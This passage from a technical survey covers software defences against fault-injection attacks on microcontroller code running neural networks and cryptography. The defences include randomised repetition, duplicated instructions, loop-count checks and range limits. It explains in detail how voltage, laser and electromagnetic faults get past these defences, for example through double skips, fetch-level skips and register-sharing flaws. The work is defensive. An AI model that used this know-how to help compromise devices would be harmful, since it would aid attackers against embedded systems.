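x = (x + r) − r

A program can add a random number r to a value x, process the sum, subtract r, and repeat this with a new random number. Without a fault, both results equal x. A fault that forces the intermediate value to zero in both runs gives −r the first time and a different number the second time, so the results don't match.

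Computer scientists call a function randomly self-reducible if a program can work out its value at x from its values at random points. Multiplication by fixed weights has this property because it is linear. If W stands for a layer's weights, then

Wx = W(x + r) − Wr

where x and r are now lists of numbers. Erata and colleagues list similar identities for integer and matrix multiplication, in which the program splits both factors into random parts and adds four partial products.

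The neuron from the first section shows which faults this catches. Its activations are 40, 25, 60, 10 and 30, and its total before scaling is 3200. The first randomised run adds the random numbers 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the activations, which raises the total, including the bias, to 3680. Subtracting the weighted sum of the random numbers alone, 480, gives 3200 again. A second run with the random numbers 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3 gives 3640 − 440 = 3200. The table compares two plain runs with these two randomised ones.

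| Fault | Two plain runs | Two randomised runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3200 and 3200 | 3200 and 3200 |
| The loop ends after one product whenever it processes the activations | 2350 and 2350 | 2120 and 2010 |
| The loop length in memory is wrong, so every loop ends after one product | 2350 and 2350 | 2350 and 2350 |
| The stored weight 50 has become −78 | −1920 and −1920 | −1920 and −1920 |

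Randomisation detects the repeated transient fault in the second row, which plain repetition misses. It does not detect the faults in the last two rows because the identity holds for any set of weights and any number of products. If a weight is corrupted, the randomised run computes the correct output for a neuron with that weight instead of the intended neuron.

The method also needs twice as many passes through the weights as plain double execution. Each randomised run of a layer takes two passes, so two runs take four. The sum of an activation and a random number may not fit in 8 bits, so the program has to store it in a wider format.

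Not every step in a network has a suitable identity. Simple subtraction doesn't work for ReLU, for example. With x = −30 and r = 50, ReLU(x + r) − ReLU(r) is 20 − 50 = −30, but ReLU(x) is 0. The sigmoid σ, an activation function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has a usable identity. The ratio σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, so the ratio for x + r is the product of the ratios for x and r. According to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Etim and others published versions of the method for small networks in 2026 that cover matrix products, convolutions and the sigmoid.

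Rounding makes it difficult to compare sigmoid results strictly. If e^x = 2, the sigmoid of x is 2/3, which an 8-bit format with steps of 1/256 stores as 171. If the random number r satisfies e^r = 3, computing the same sigmoid from the rounded sigmoids of x + r and r gives 170. Another value of r may give 171, so the program would have to accept small differences.

### How well randomised repetition works on cryptographic code

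Erata and colleagues developed their method for cryptography, partly because plain repetition of a cryptographic computation also gives someone who measures the chip's power consumption more chances to observe the same secret values. Random inputs change those values from run to run.

In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility in Cryptographic Code against Physical Attacks*, the shorter version of the work, Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a Cortex-M4 with voltage glitches. They applied ten randomised repetitions and a majority vote to four mathematical operations, and used the protected operations in two complete cryptographic algorithms. They put each of these six programs through 1280 trials with protection and 1280 without. The unprotected programs each gave between 63 and 196 wrong outputs and the protected ones between 1 and 14, an average reduction of 95.4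 per cent.

The remaining wrong outputs are surprising because each trial used one glitch, and a glitch that spoils only one of ten repetitions cannot change a majority vote. The errors must have come from the vote or other unrepeated code, or from a disturbance that affected several repetitions at once. Erata and colleagues saw glitches damage memory management without crashing the program, so that the error passed silently into the next operation, and they counted these cases as successful attacks.

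A skilled adversary could probably succeed more often than the glitches in this test did. For most of the programs, Erata and colleagues used the same number of glitches after adding the protection but spread them over a much longer run. The 95.4 per cent reduction is therefore an average over many moments, whereas an adversary would target the few at which a glitch still works.

Their mathematical argument also depends on independent faults. If each call to the original function fails with a probability of at most ε, a randomised repetition with two calls is correct with a probability p of at least 1 − 2ε. For ε = 1 per cent, p is at least 98 per cent. A single randomised repetition is thus more exposed than a single plain run, because it does twice the work, and the protection comes from repeating it. To keep the chance of a wrong vote below δ, their general bound requires

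n = 2p ln(1/δ) / (p − ½)²

repetitions. With p = 0.98 and δ = 0.001, n is 59. This is very cautious, since a direct calculation gives a failure rate of 0.12 per cent for three repetitions and 0.008 per cent for five. (The special formula that Erata and colleagues print for their own method must contain a slip, because in it n falls as faults become more likely.)

The bound holds only if p is above one half. The LATCH pulses succeed 34.3 per cent of the time, so with two calls p is only guaranteed to be at least 0.31, and the bound is not guaranteed to hold against an adversary who attacks every call.

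Erata and colleagues name the random number generator as another weak point. If a fault makes it return zero each time, x + r equals x, and the program reverts to plain repetition without raising an alarm. They point to a simple partial remedy, comparing successive random numbers and reacting if they are equal.

### A protected memory copy

The LATCH researchers tried randomised repetition on the routine that copies a picture into the network's input buffer. For each byte, the protected routine loads the value from memory, adds a random number and subtracts it again. It then repeats all three steps with another random number. If the results match, it stores the byte, reads it back from its destination and compares it once more, because a fault can affect the store as well as the load.

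They aimed 500 electromagnetic pulses at one point in this routine. To make alarms visible, the program filled the rest of the picture with the value 255 whenever it detected a fault. This happened in 107 trials (21.4 per cent), and no pulse produced an undetected change. The true rate of undetected changes at that point is therefore probably below 0.6 per cent. The result is weak evidence about other points in the routine, such as the comparisons.

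The test also does not measure the benefit of the random numbers. If the routine had loaded the byte twice and compared the values directly, a single fault in one load would still have caused a mismatch. Whether the random numbers help against two faults depends on where the faults occur. Suppose the byte is 73 and the random numbers are 20 and 90. If faults set both sums to zero after the additions, subtracting the random numbers gives −20 and −90, and the program raises an alarm. If faults set both loaded bytes to zero before the additions, the results are 0 and 0, and the wrong byte passes. The LATCH pulses on a load instruction did set the byte to zero, so this double fault is a realistic concern. The researchers could not test it because their equipment needed too long to recover between strong pulses.

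Going by the published code, this routine takes 14 instructions to copy a byte instead of two, not counting the loop and random number generation. For a 784-pixel image, this adds about 9400 instructions, very few compared with the millions of multiply-accumulates that follow.

### The two-lane multiply-accumulate

The convolutions are much more expensive to protect. On a Cortex-M4, optimised libraries use an instruction called SMLAD, which treats each 32-bit register as two 16-bit lanes. According to Keil's *CMSIS-Core (Cortex-M)*, it performs two signed 16-bit multiplications and adds both products to a 32-bit accumulator. For lanes a₀ and a₁ in one register, b₀ and b₁ in another, and an accumulator c,

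SMLAD(a, b, c) = a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ + c

Since this is linear in a, the LATCH researchers could protect it in the same way as a whole layer:

```
y1 = SMLAD(a + r1, b, c) - SMLAD(r1, b, 0)
y2 = SMLAD(a + r2, b, c) - SMLAD(r2, b, 0)
if y1 != y2: stop
result = y1
```

The identity is correct only if the program adds the lanes separately. The published code uses the ordinary ADD instruction, which treats the register as one 32-bit number, so a carry from the low lane changes the upper one. For example, if a = (−1, 2), r1 = (1, 3) and b = (4, 10), with the low lane first, and c = 0, the correct result is −1 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 16.

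| Step | Ordinary addition | Lane-wise addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a + r1 | (0, 6) | (0, 5) |
| SMLAD(a + r1, b, 0) | 60 | 50 |
| SMLAD(r1, b, 0) | 34 | 34 |
| Difference | 26 | 16 |

The processor stores −1 as sixteen ones, so adding 1 sets the low lane to zero and carries 1 into the upper lane. This makes the result too large by b₁, which is 10. If r2 is (2, 5), ordinary addition produces the lanes (1, 8), and the second result is 84 − 58 = 26. The two results agree, so the program continues with a wrong value even though no fault has occurred.

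How often a carry occurs depends on the data. If the random lane can take any 16-bit value, a low lane of −1 causes a carry for all but one of the 65,536 possibilities, so both results are almost always wrong by the same amount. A low lane of 40 causes a carry for only 40 of them, but when a carry occurs, usually only one of the two results is wrong and the program stops needlessly. Even 40 in 65,536 is too often for a network that executes more than a million SMLAD instructions per picture.

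The repair is to replace ADD with SADD16, a Cortex-M4 instruction that adds the two lanes separately, so it takes no extra instructions. The random lanes must also be small enough for each sum to fit in 16 bits. For example, adding a random 32,767 to a lane of 2 wraps around to −32,767, and the identity fails again. Random 8-bit numbers avoid this when the data is also 8-bit.

Even with the right addition, the two instances share the registers for a, b and c, which earlier instructions have loaded. If b₀ is wrong before the block starts, both instances compute the same wrong product. They also share the register that supplies the zero, so if it contains 7 instead, both results are 7 too low. The instances in the protected copy are more independent because each loads the byte from memory separately.

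The instruction after the comparison is also vulnerable. It copies y1 into the result register, and if a fault skips it, the register keeps its old value and no later check catches the error. A single skip can therefore defeat the block as published.

The LATCH researchers state that the check assumes a fault in at most one of the two instances. In simulation, they found eight pairs of instructions whose loss lets a wrong result through. Their code suggests that each pair combines one of the four instructions in the first instance, which produces the result, with either the comparison or the branch that follows the comparison. Such double faults are possible in practice. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, describe how to use several voltage glitches against the glitch protections on chips with TrustZone-M, Arm's system for separating trusted from untrusted software.

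The LATCH researchers say the protection replaces one instruction with ten and doubles the registers in use from four to eight. But the published code names ten registers, plus one for the result. The processor has thirteen general-purpose registers, and optimised convolution code already uses all of them, so the program would have to move values to memory and back, which slows it further. The researchers expect the whole network to run about ten times slower. Simply repeating SMLAD, with a comparison and a branch, would take four instructions.

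The clothing classifier would need about 1.5 million SMLAD instructions per picture. The randomised version adds about 13 million instructions and uses 3 million random values. Applying the same identity to whole layers would need only four times the original number of multiplications and far fewer random values, but the program would need memory for the randomised inputs. Checksums, covered in a later section, test a matrix product without repeating it and add much less overhead.

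## Redundant instruction sequences against skipped instructions

A program can also repeat its work one machine instruction at a time, with two copies of every instruction. If a fault skips one copy, the other still runs, so the program continues with the right result and needs no comparison or vote. Moro and colleagues worked out how to do this for Thumb-2, the instruction set of the Cortex-M4 and related Arm processors. Plain copying isn't enough, because many instructions have a different effect the second time they run.

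### Writing an instruction twice

An instruction is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For example, ADD r3, r1, r2 is idempotent because it puts the sum of r1 and r2 into r3, and a second run reads the same inputs and writes the same sum. Most loads, stores, comparisons and jumps are also idempotent. Moro and colleagues write each of these idempotent instructions twice.

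ADD r1, r1, r3 is different because it overwrites one of its own inputs. Suppose r1 holds a running sum of 350 and r3 holds 2000. The first copy changes r1 to 2350 and the second changes it to 4350, so the pair gives the right answer only if a fault removes one of them. Moro and colleagues therefore split the instruction with the help of a spare register, here rx:

```
MOV rx, r1        ; copy r1 to the spare register
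MOV rx, r1
ADD r1, rx, r3    ; add, starting from the copy
ADD r1, rx, r3
```

The table goes through every possible single skip.

| Skipped instruction | rx before the additions | r1 at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 350 | 2350 |
| First MOV | 350, from the second MOV | 2350 |
| Second MOV | 350, from the first MOV | 2350 |
| First ADD | 350 | 2350, from the second ADD |
| Second ADD | 350 | 2350, from the first ADD |

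The sequence takes four instructions instead of one and adds 6 to 10 bytes. It also needs a register whose old value the program no longer uses.

Function calls need their own replacement sequence because the BL instruction jumps to a function and saves the return address, so duplicating it would call the function twice. The replacement computes the return address, puts it in the register that BL would have used, and makes an ordinary jump, with each step written twice. The return address lies after both jumps, so the function runs exactly once, whichever jump starts it. Thumb-2 can also make up to four instructions conditional without a branch. Moro and colleagues turn such a block into an if-then-else with branches and then duplicate each instruction.

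The replacement for UMLAL, which adds a 64-bit product to a 64-bit sum, has the highest overhead. It takes 14 instructions and four extra registers, partly because it has to save and restore the flags. (Quantised networks with 32-bit accumulators don't need UMLAL.) A few instructions have no general replacement. ADCS, for example, both reads and writes the carry flag, and its replacement works only if the program doesn't use the flags afterwards. Moro and colleagues found no replacement at all for the instructions that control coprocessors or synchronise with external systems.

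### What the proof covers

Moro and colleagues checked their sequences with a model checker, a tool that examines every possible run of a small system. It confirmed that, for all starting values and any single skip, each sequence ends with the same values as the original instruction in all the registers and flags that the program still needs, except as noted for ADCS. To keep the calculation small, the researchers modelled 4-bit registers, and checking each instruction took less than a second. The results were the same with 16-bit registers, but checking UMLAL took 29 hours.

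Every sequence ends in the correct state, so the next one starts from it. A program can therefore finish with the right result even if one instruction is skipped in each of many sequences. This is useful for a neural network, where an adversary may be able to inject one fault per neuron.

The proof assumes that data is intact and that no instruction turns into a different one. It doesn't apply, for example, if a load returns −78 instead of 50. *ARMORY* (2021) presents a simulator that tries every possible fault of a given type on an Arm program, and its results show how much these assumptions matter. One test program runs the last part of AES encryption. The simulator counted a fault as exploitable if the fault produced the kind of wrong output from which an attacker can work out the key. The table shows the counts for one compiler setting.

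| Fault | Exploitable faults without protection | With redundant sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One instruction skipped once | 568 | 0 |
| One stored instruction permanently without effect | 24 | 0 |
| One bit flipped in an instruction, once | 8082 | 11,060 |
| One bit flipped in a register until the program overwrites it | 7452 | 20,850 |
| One bit flipped in a register during one instruction | 18,010 | 13,460 |

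The second row shows an advantage of duplicating instructions over repeating a whole function. The two copies of an instruction occupy different bytes of memory, so if one is damaged, the other is still intact, whereas both runs of a repeated function would execute the same damaged code.

The increases occur because the protected program executes 3848 instructions instead of 1320, so there are more instructions to corrupt and values stay in registers longer before the program uses them. Over all fault types, the number of exploitable faults rose by about 40 per cent. In the other test program, which checks a device's firmware before starting it, the number rose to between 5 and 29 times its original value, although the starting numbers were small. Many of the new faults flipped a bit in a branch so that it jumped past the check. Adding a check on the order in which the program runs its blocks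 removed nearly all of these faults.

These figures count possibilities and don't give the probability of hitting any of them. They also use a definition of "exploitable" that doesn't suit a neural network, where a slightly wrong activation often changes nothing. But a duplicated inference program would run longer too, and its activations and partial sums would spend more time in registers, so a designer who expects corrupted data as well as skips can't assume duplication is harmless.

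Moro and colleagues measured the overhead of their scheme on two versions of AES and on the hash function SHA-0.

| Program | Extra running time | Extra code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AES, their own version | 114% | 202% |
| AES, from the MiBench collection | 186% | 190% |
| SHA-0, from MiBench | 123% | 178% |
| AES, their own version, last two rounds only | 19% | 283% |

Redundant sequences add more running time than running a function twice and comparing the results, which would add about 100 per cent. However, they let the program finish correctly after a skip, and two faults some distance apart don't defeat the protection.

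In the last row, protecting less of the program made the code larger. This is probably because all AES rounds share the same code, so the program needs an ordinary version for the early rounds and a protected one for the last two. A neural network library usually has one convolution routine for all the convolutional layers, so a program that protects only one layer would likewise need a second copy of the routine.

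### The loop of multiply-accumulates

In the five-instruction loop from the first section, only the branch is idempotent. Duplicating any of the other four instructions would break the program even without a fault. Each load also advances its address register, so two copies would skip every other activation and weight. Two copies of SUBS would take the counter from 5 to 3, 1 and −1, so it would miss zero and the loop would run far past the end of the arrays.

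A duplicated multiply-accumulate instruction would add every product twice. In the example neuron, the products add up to 2850 and the bias is 350, so the total would be 350 + 2 × 2850 = 6050, and the neuron would output 95 instead of 50.

The remedy is to alternate between two accumulator registers. MLA r7, r4, r5, r6 multiplies r4 by r5, adds the old sum from r6 and writes the new sum to r7. Since r6 doesn't change, a second copy writes the same value to r7. For the next product, the two registers swap roles. The loop counter can alternate between r2 and r3 in the same way, and it can also serve as the position in both arrays, so the loads no longer have to advance an address. In the protected program, every line below appears twice in a row:

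```
loop: LDRSB r4, [r0, r2]      ; load activation number r2
      LDRSB r5, [r1, r2]      ; load weight number r2
      MLA   r7, r4, r5, r6    ; new sum in r7, old sum in r6
      SUBS  r3, r2, #1        ; new count in r3; set the flags
      BEQ   odd               ; if the count is zero, stop
      LDRSB r4, [r0, r3]
      LDRSB r5, [r1, r3]
      MLA   r6, r4, r5, r7    ; new sum in r6, old sum in r7
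      SUBS  r2, r3, #1        ; new count in r2; set the flags
      BNE   loop              ; if the count is not zero, continue
      B     done
odd:  MOV   r6, r7            ; the final sum was in r7
done:
```

Here r0 and r1 hold the addresses one byte before the two arrays, and the loop works from the last pair to the first. The sum starts at the bias of 350, then becomes −250 in r7, 750 in r6, 1950 in r7, 1200 in r6 and 3200 in r7. The last MOV copies 3200 to r6, and the neuron outputs 50 as before.

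This loop executes at most ten instructions per product, twice as many as the original. A line-by-line translation with the general rules would need 22, because both loads, the MLA and the SUBS would each need extra moves or additions. Using the cycle counts from the first section, the protected loop takes 14 or 15 clock cycles per product, compared with 8 to 10 for the original. (The section on checksums gives measured running times for whole layers.)

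Optimised convolution code is harder to change because it already uses all the general-purpose registers, so the program has to save a value to memory to free one as a spare. One spare register is enough for all the accumulators. Once both copies of an instruction have written the new sum to it, the register that held the old sum becomes the spare for the next accumulator.

If a fault skips the first BNE, the second one branches back to the start of the loop. Duplicating the branch doesn't protect against a wrong loop length in memory, because both copies depend on that value. The loop counter checks in the next section address this case.

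Protecting only the outer loops adds very little computation. In the first layer of the clothing classifier tested by Gaine and colleagues, a plain implementation reaches the end of the filter loop 32 times per picture, whereas the network's innermost loops run about 3 million times in total. In their laser test, a skip at the end of the filter loop reduced accuracy to 10 per cent. A second compare and branch would have prevented this with a few dozen extra instructions.

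### The bias and ReLU

The simulated bias fault in the same classifier, in which a neuron's sum starts from a memory address, also has a low-overhead remedy. Skipping LDR r6, [r6] can cause this fault. The instruction replaces the address in r6 with the value stored at that address, so a skip leaves the address in r6. A second copy of the instruction would use the bias as an address and probably crash the program. If the address is in r8 instead, LDR r6, [r8] is idempotent, so the program can run it twice.

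The version of ReLU that uses a branch consists of three idempotent instructions once the program has loaded the value:

```
      CMP   r4, #0            ; compare the value with zero
      BGE   next              ; if it is zero or more, leave it
      STRB  r5, [r0]          ; otherwise overwrite it; r5 holds 0
next:
```

Without protection, skipping the store leaves a negative value such as −30 in memory. Skipping the branch replaces a correct 50 with 0. Skipping the comparison makes the branch use flags from an earlier instruction, so the outcome depends on that instruction. Writing each instruction twice prevents all three errors.

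ReLU as a whole is also idempotent, since replacing negative values with zero a second time changes nothing. A program can therefore run ReLU over a layer's outputs and later repeat the pass, with thousands of instructions between the two copies. The second pass sets to 0 a −30 that the first pass missed, but it can't restore a 50 that the first pass wrongly set to 0, so the branch still needs its own copy.

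### Comparing the two results

Duplicated instructions don't reliably correct wrong data, because the program keeps whatever the second copy writes. In 2010, Barenghi and others proposed a scheme that puts the second result in a different register and compares the two. For a weight, it looks like this:

```
LDRSB r5, [r1, r2]      ; load the weight
LDRSB r8, [r1, r2]      ; load it again into another register
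CMP   r5, r8
BNE   error             ; if they differ, raise an alarm
```

The table compares the two methods for the weight 50, assuming that the registers held other values before.

| Fault | Two loads into one register | Two loads and a comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either load skipped | 50 | Alarm |
| First load returns −78 | 50, from the second load | Alarm |
| Second load returns −78 | −78 | Alarm |
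| Stored weight is −78 | −78 | −78 |

The comparison detects all the transient errors, but the program must repeat the load before it can continue. The comparison takes four instructions, needs a second register and changes the flags. Barenghi and others covered only the instructions they needed for AES, which left them four free registers. The method doesn't work directly for branches because they produce no result to compare.

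EDDI, a compiler method from 2002, keeps two separate sets of registers and data, performs each operation on both, and compares the results only before a store or a branch rather than after every instruction. In the neuron, it would compute two sums side by side and compare them after adding all the products. If a fault skipped the multiplication that gives 2000 in one of them, the sums would be 1200 and 3200. The original form of EDDI also keeps a second copy of the data in memory, so it can detect a corrupted weight but needs twice the memory for the weights.

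The store itself is still vulnerable because a fault can affect the value or the address after the comparison. A later method, nZDC (near-zero silent data corruption), reads each stored value back and compares it with the second copy. The LATCH researchers did the same in their protected memory copy.

Reading a value back after a store doesn't undo a write to the wrong address. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) discusses this problem for CHERI, a processor extension that checks whether each memory access stays within its permitted range. If a fault disables the check inside a store instruction, the store goes ahead and repeating the instruction can't reverse it, so the program needs a separate check before the store. For a layer's outputs, it could compute each address in two registers and compare the two results before writing. Otherwise, a wrong address could overwrite another value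 in the arena with an activation, and a second, correct store wouldn't restore that value.

### Insertion by a compiler

Adding redundant instructions by hand is slow and leads to mistakes. Writing each line of C twice doesn't solve the problem, because the compiler normally removes redundant calculations. Barry, Couroussé and Robisson (2016), in *Compilation of a Countermeasure Against Instruction-Skip Fault Attacks*, therefore modified LLVM, a widely used compiler, to duplicate the instructions automatically.

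The compiler first avoids instructions that are hard to duplicate, for example by replacing a multiply-accumulate with a separate multiplication and addition. When it assigns registers, it never lets an instruction write its result to one of its own inputs, so it produces ADD r2, r0, r1 where an ordinary compiler would often produce ADD r0, r0, r1. After these steps, more than 95 per cent of the instructions are idempotent. The compiler rewrites the rest, such as function calls and stores that also advance an address, and then duplicates every instruction.

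It can then rearrange the copies to make better use of the processor. In Barry and colleagues' example, changing the order from ADD, ADD, LDR, LDR to ADD, LDR, LDR, ADD saves time.

On Moro and colleagues' AES program, the running time rose by a factor of 1.69 to 2.09, depending on the compiler's optimisation level, compared with 2.14 for the hand-made version. The difference was larger for the MiBench version, with factors of 1.76 to 1.92 instead of 2.86.

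The percentage increases in code size are not comparable between the two studies. Barry and colleagues report increases of only 8 to 25 per cent, but their unprotected AES program takes up 11,808 bytes in one test, compared with 490 bytes in the work by Moro and colleagues, presumably because the larger number includes library and start-up code. In that test, duplication added 2000 bytes, compared with 990 for the hand-made version.

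Splitting every multiply-accumulate in a network into two instructions is unnecessary. The compiler would turn each one into four instructions (two multiplications and two additions), while alternating accumulators takes only two. A compiler could alternate the accumulators automatically, since it already chooses each instruction's registers.

### Two instructions lost at once

The proof covers one skip per sequence. In the four-instruction sequence for ADD r1, r1, r3, skipping two neighbouring instructions gives a wrong result in two of the three possible cases. Skipping both MOVs makes the program add 2000 to whatever rx held before, and skipping both ADDs leaves the sum at 350. Skipping the second MOV and the first ADD does no harm.

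A single fault can cause such a double skip by disturbing a fetch that contains both copies of an instruction. Thumb-2 instructions are 16 or 32 bits long, and the Cortex-M3, a close relative of the M4, fetches 32 bits at a time, so one fetch can contain two copies of a 16-bit instruction.

Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks*, tested a redundant instruction sequence for a function call by applying electromagnetic pulses. With 16-bit encodings, the sequence gave no useful protection. When they forced the assembler to use the 32-bit form of every instruction, very few pulses still changed the function's result. The 32-bit form also makes corruption easier to detect, because most corrupted 32-bit instructions are invalid and cause the processor to raise an error. Almost every 16-bit pattern is a valid instruction,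 so a corrupted 16-bit instruction usually becomes a different one that the processor runs.

The protected neuron loop would be vulnerable if it used 16-bit encodings where possible. Every instruction in it except MLA fits in 16 bits, so if the loop starts at a 32-bit boundary, both copies of each short instruction share a fetch. If a fault removes both copies of BNE when the loop first reaches them, the sum contains only two products and stands at 750, and the neuron outputs 12 instead of 50. With 32-bit encodings, the code for each product grows from 24 to 40 bytes.

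The long instructions must also start at 32-bit boundaries. Otherwise each fetch contains the end of one instruction and the beginning of the next. According to Michelland (2025), in *Secure compilation—with the compiler, not against*, skipping a whole fetch can corrupt instructions as well as remove them, and researchers have found this on both Arm and RISC-V processors. (RISC-V is an open instruction set that many chip makers use.)

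*Fetch Skips Hardening*, a software package for studying these faults, describes another variant in which the processor repeats four bytes of code instead of skipping them. Idempotent instructions usually still give the correct result, but not always. If the second MOV and the first ADD of the four-instruction sequence share a fetch and the processor repeats it, r1 first becomes 2350, the repeated MOV copies that value to rx, and the repeated ADD sets r1 to 4350. Aligning the sequence so that the two MOVs share a fetch avoids this problem, but then one skipped fetch removes both MOVs. Long encodings avoid both problems.

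Even with long encodings, the results on a larger program were mixed. Moro and colleagues protected a function in FreeRTOS, a small operating system. The function removes the processor's special privileges before the first task starts. The redundant sequences worked well against only one of the two types of pulse. The researchers think the other type changed instructions instead of skipping them.

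They also tested the method of Barenghi and others on 14 FreeRTOS instructions that prepare a new task. Protecting only the three loads helped moderately, while protecting all 14 instructions left fewer than 20 wrong outputs at each pulse strength. Comparison therefore worked better than plain duplication, though the tested code contained no branches.

Later experiments produced longer skips. *Experimental Analysis of the Laser-Induced Instruction Skip Fault Model* (2019) reports that a laser can skip any number of instructions, including whole sections of a program. In *Experimental analysis of the electromagnetic instruction skip fault model* (2021), Dutertre, Menu and colleagues skipped several consecutive instructions with electromagnetic pulses and used this to defeat a defence based on duplication.

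A single disturbance can also cause both skipped instructions and wrong data. In *Future Result Capture*, Boulifa, Chehab and colleagues (2026) disturbed a commercial RISC-V processor while it ran simple arithmetic. The instruction they hit stored the result of the instruction after it, and they saw a repeatable pattern over the next six instructions. The table applies this pattern to a program with four duplicated instructions, A to D, starting at the first copy of A.

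| Instruction | First copy | Second copy | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Stores the result of the second copy | Skipped | Right |
| B | Runs normally | Skipped | Right |
| C | Wrong result | Wrong result | Wrong |
| D | Skipped | Runs normally | Right |

Instruction A survives the fault because the next result is also A's, but the fault corrupts both copies of instruction C. Comparing the two results of C would detect the error unless the wrong results were equal. All the instructions in this experiment were already 32 bits long and properly aligned, so using long encodings would not have prevented this pattern.

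Schaumont's *Software Fault Resistance is Futile* describes a similar result that Ghalaty presented in 2016. One well-placed fault could break several published software defences if it was not the kind their designers had assumed.

### Defences against longer skips

The simplest response is to put the copies further apart. If two copies are d instructions apart, a run of up to d skips can't remove both. In the neuron loop, the program can run the two loads, the MLA and the SUBS as a group and then run the group again, because none of the four overwrites a value that the group needs as input. This puts the copies four instructions apart instead of one. If a fault skips the first MLA and SUBS and the next two loads, the first loads and the second MLA and SUBS still complete the group's computation.

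The branch can't join the group because, if its first copy left the loop, the second copies of the other instructions would never run, and an earlier skip among the first copies would go uncorrected. But the next pair of loads can go between the two copies of BEQ, since loads don't change the flags and their results aren't needed if the program leaves the loop. The rearrangement that Barry and colleagues use for speed also separates some copies, but in their example the two loads remain next to each other.

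Spacing alone can't stop a laser that skips instructions for as long as the attacker wants. *Software countermeasures against the multiple instructions skip fault model* (Khuat, Dutertre and Danger, 2024) therefore uses a hardware counter to detect long skips. The countermeasure rewrites instructions in idempotent form, duplicates them in groups and places instructions that increase the counter between the groups. At the end, the program can compare the count with the expected number. An unbroken run of skips that removes both copies of an instruction also removes any counting instruction between them, so the count comes out too low. If the counting instruction came after both copies, a skip could remove the pair and leave the count correct.

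Khuat and colleagues also propose inserting "sensitive instructions" into a block of code as sensors. A fault that disturbs the block should also disturb these instructions and leave a trace that the program can check. The choice of instructions depends on how the fault changes individual bits. On their chip, faults turned ones into zeros, so instructions whose encoding contains many ones would presumably make good sensors, but other chips may need different instructions.

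Michelland describes a scheme that adds a small circuit to the processor. The circuit computes a checksum of the instructions as they run, and the program tests the checksum before every jump. This detects both skipped and altered instructions, but the circuit can't be added to chips already on sale.

Geier, Auer and colleagues (2023) use only software. Their compiler extension, *CompaSeC*, builds on methods designed to protect against random faults, which alone did not stop every deliberate skip. It can also protect only selected functions to save time and memory.

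In *Duplication-Based Fault Tolerance for RISC-V Embedded Software*, Bezsmertnyi, Cioranesco and Eisenbarth (2024) duplicate only the instructions that an attacker could exploit by skipping them. They find these by running the firmware on a processor emulated in a reconfigurable chip and skipping instructions, a search that a custom debugger makes ten times faster. In a neural network, the method suits loops, calls and branches better than arithmetic, because a hidden backdoor can let a normally harmless activation error determine the output.

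The table shows how researchers evaluated these defences.

| Defence | Evaluation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies in separate groups, without a counter | None | None |
| Duplicated groups with a hardware counter, Khuat and colleagues | Laser and electromagnetic faults on a 32-bit microcontroller | Effective at detecting multiple skips, which succeeded every time in preliminary tests |
| Sensitive instructions, Khuat and colleagues | The same tests | Also effective |
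| Checksum of executed instructions, Michelland | Formal proof | A skipped fetch leads to a crash or an alarm |
| *CompaSeC* | Secure boot program on a RISC-V processor, with one to four skips | No vulnerabilities left |
| Selective duplication, Bezsmertnyi and colleagues | Firmware on an emulated RISC-V processor | Better fault tolerance, with minimal extra time and code |

None of the tests of redundant sequences or of the defences against longer skips used a neural network; they used encryption, secure boot, an operating system and short test programs. The single-skip proof carries over to inference code because it applies to each instruction separately, whatever the program does. The results for multiple skips are less certain to carry over because they depend on the chip and on how the code is laid out in memory. A network's inner loop is also a demanding case because any counting or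 sensor instruction added to it runs millions of times.

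## Checks on loops, branches and activation functions

Every correct inference has certain properties. For example, a layer with 32 filters runs its filter loop 32 times, and softmax outputs add up to one. Checking such a property usually takes much less time than repeating the computation, but it detects only faults that break the property.

### Loop counts and layer flags

In the clothing classifier that Gaine and colleagues tested, skipping one branch instruction could end the filter loop after the first filter. The loop counter is then 1 instead of 32, so a single comparison after the loop detects the fault. The program should compare the counter with a constant in its code. If it instead reads the expected number from the memory location that also controls the loop, the comparison misses a fault that changes this location to 1.

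The counter can also end at the right value even if the loop ran incorrectly. Gaine and colleagues point out that the program omits one filter if the instruction that increases the counter runs twice. For example, the counter might go from 4 to 6 and still reach 32. A separate count of completed filters would end at 31.

The five-line neuron loop from the first section counts down to zero, so its counter ends at zero even if a fault changes it from 5 to 1 at the start. However, each load also advances an address, so after a correct run with five inputs, both addresses are 5 higher than before. The table shows where they end after various faults.

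| Fault | Activation address | Weight address | Address check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +5 | +5 | Passes, correct |
| BNE skipped in the first pass | +1 | +1 | Alarm |
| Counter changes from 5 to 1 at the start | +1 | +1 | Alarm |
| One SUBS skipped | +6 | +6 | Alarm |
| One weight load skipped | +5 | +4 | Alarm |
| One MLA skipped | +5 | +5 | Passes, wrong |
| One load returns a wrong value | +5 | +5 | Passes, wrong |

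This check adds two comparisons per neuron, whereas duplicating instructions adds work for every product. It protects the loop but not the arithmetic inside it.

A fault can also skip the call to a whole layer. To detect this, each layer can set a flag after it passes its loop check, and the program can test all the flags before it releases the prediction. The program must clear the flags before each inference, because a flag left over from the previous one would hide a skipped layer.

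Control-flow integrity extends this idea to the whole program. It tracks the order in which blocks of code run and raises an alarm if the program takes a path that its design doesn't allow. Gaine and colleagues consider it a promising alternative to local checks. But Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAED* that a fault can also divert a program onto a different permitted path. For example, a fault can make the program leave a loop early through the loop's permitted exit, so the program still needs the loop count.

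### Range limits

Gaine and colleagues undid the simulated bias faults in the classifier's first fully connected layer using a range check with a limit of ±2048. The program has to apply the check before it clamps each neuron's sum to 8 bits, because every clamped value is within the valid range. The check takes two comparisons for each of the layer's 24 neurons, which adds almost nothing to the running time.

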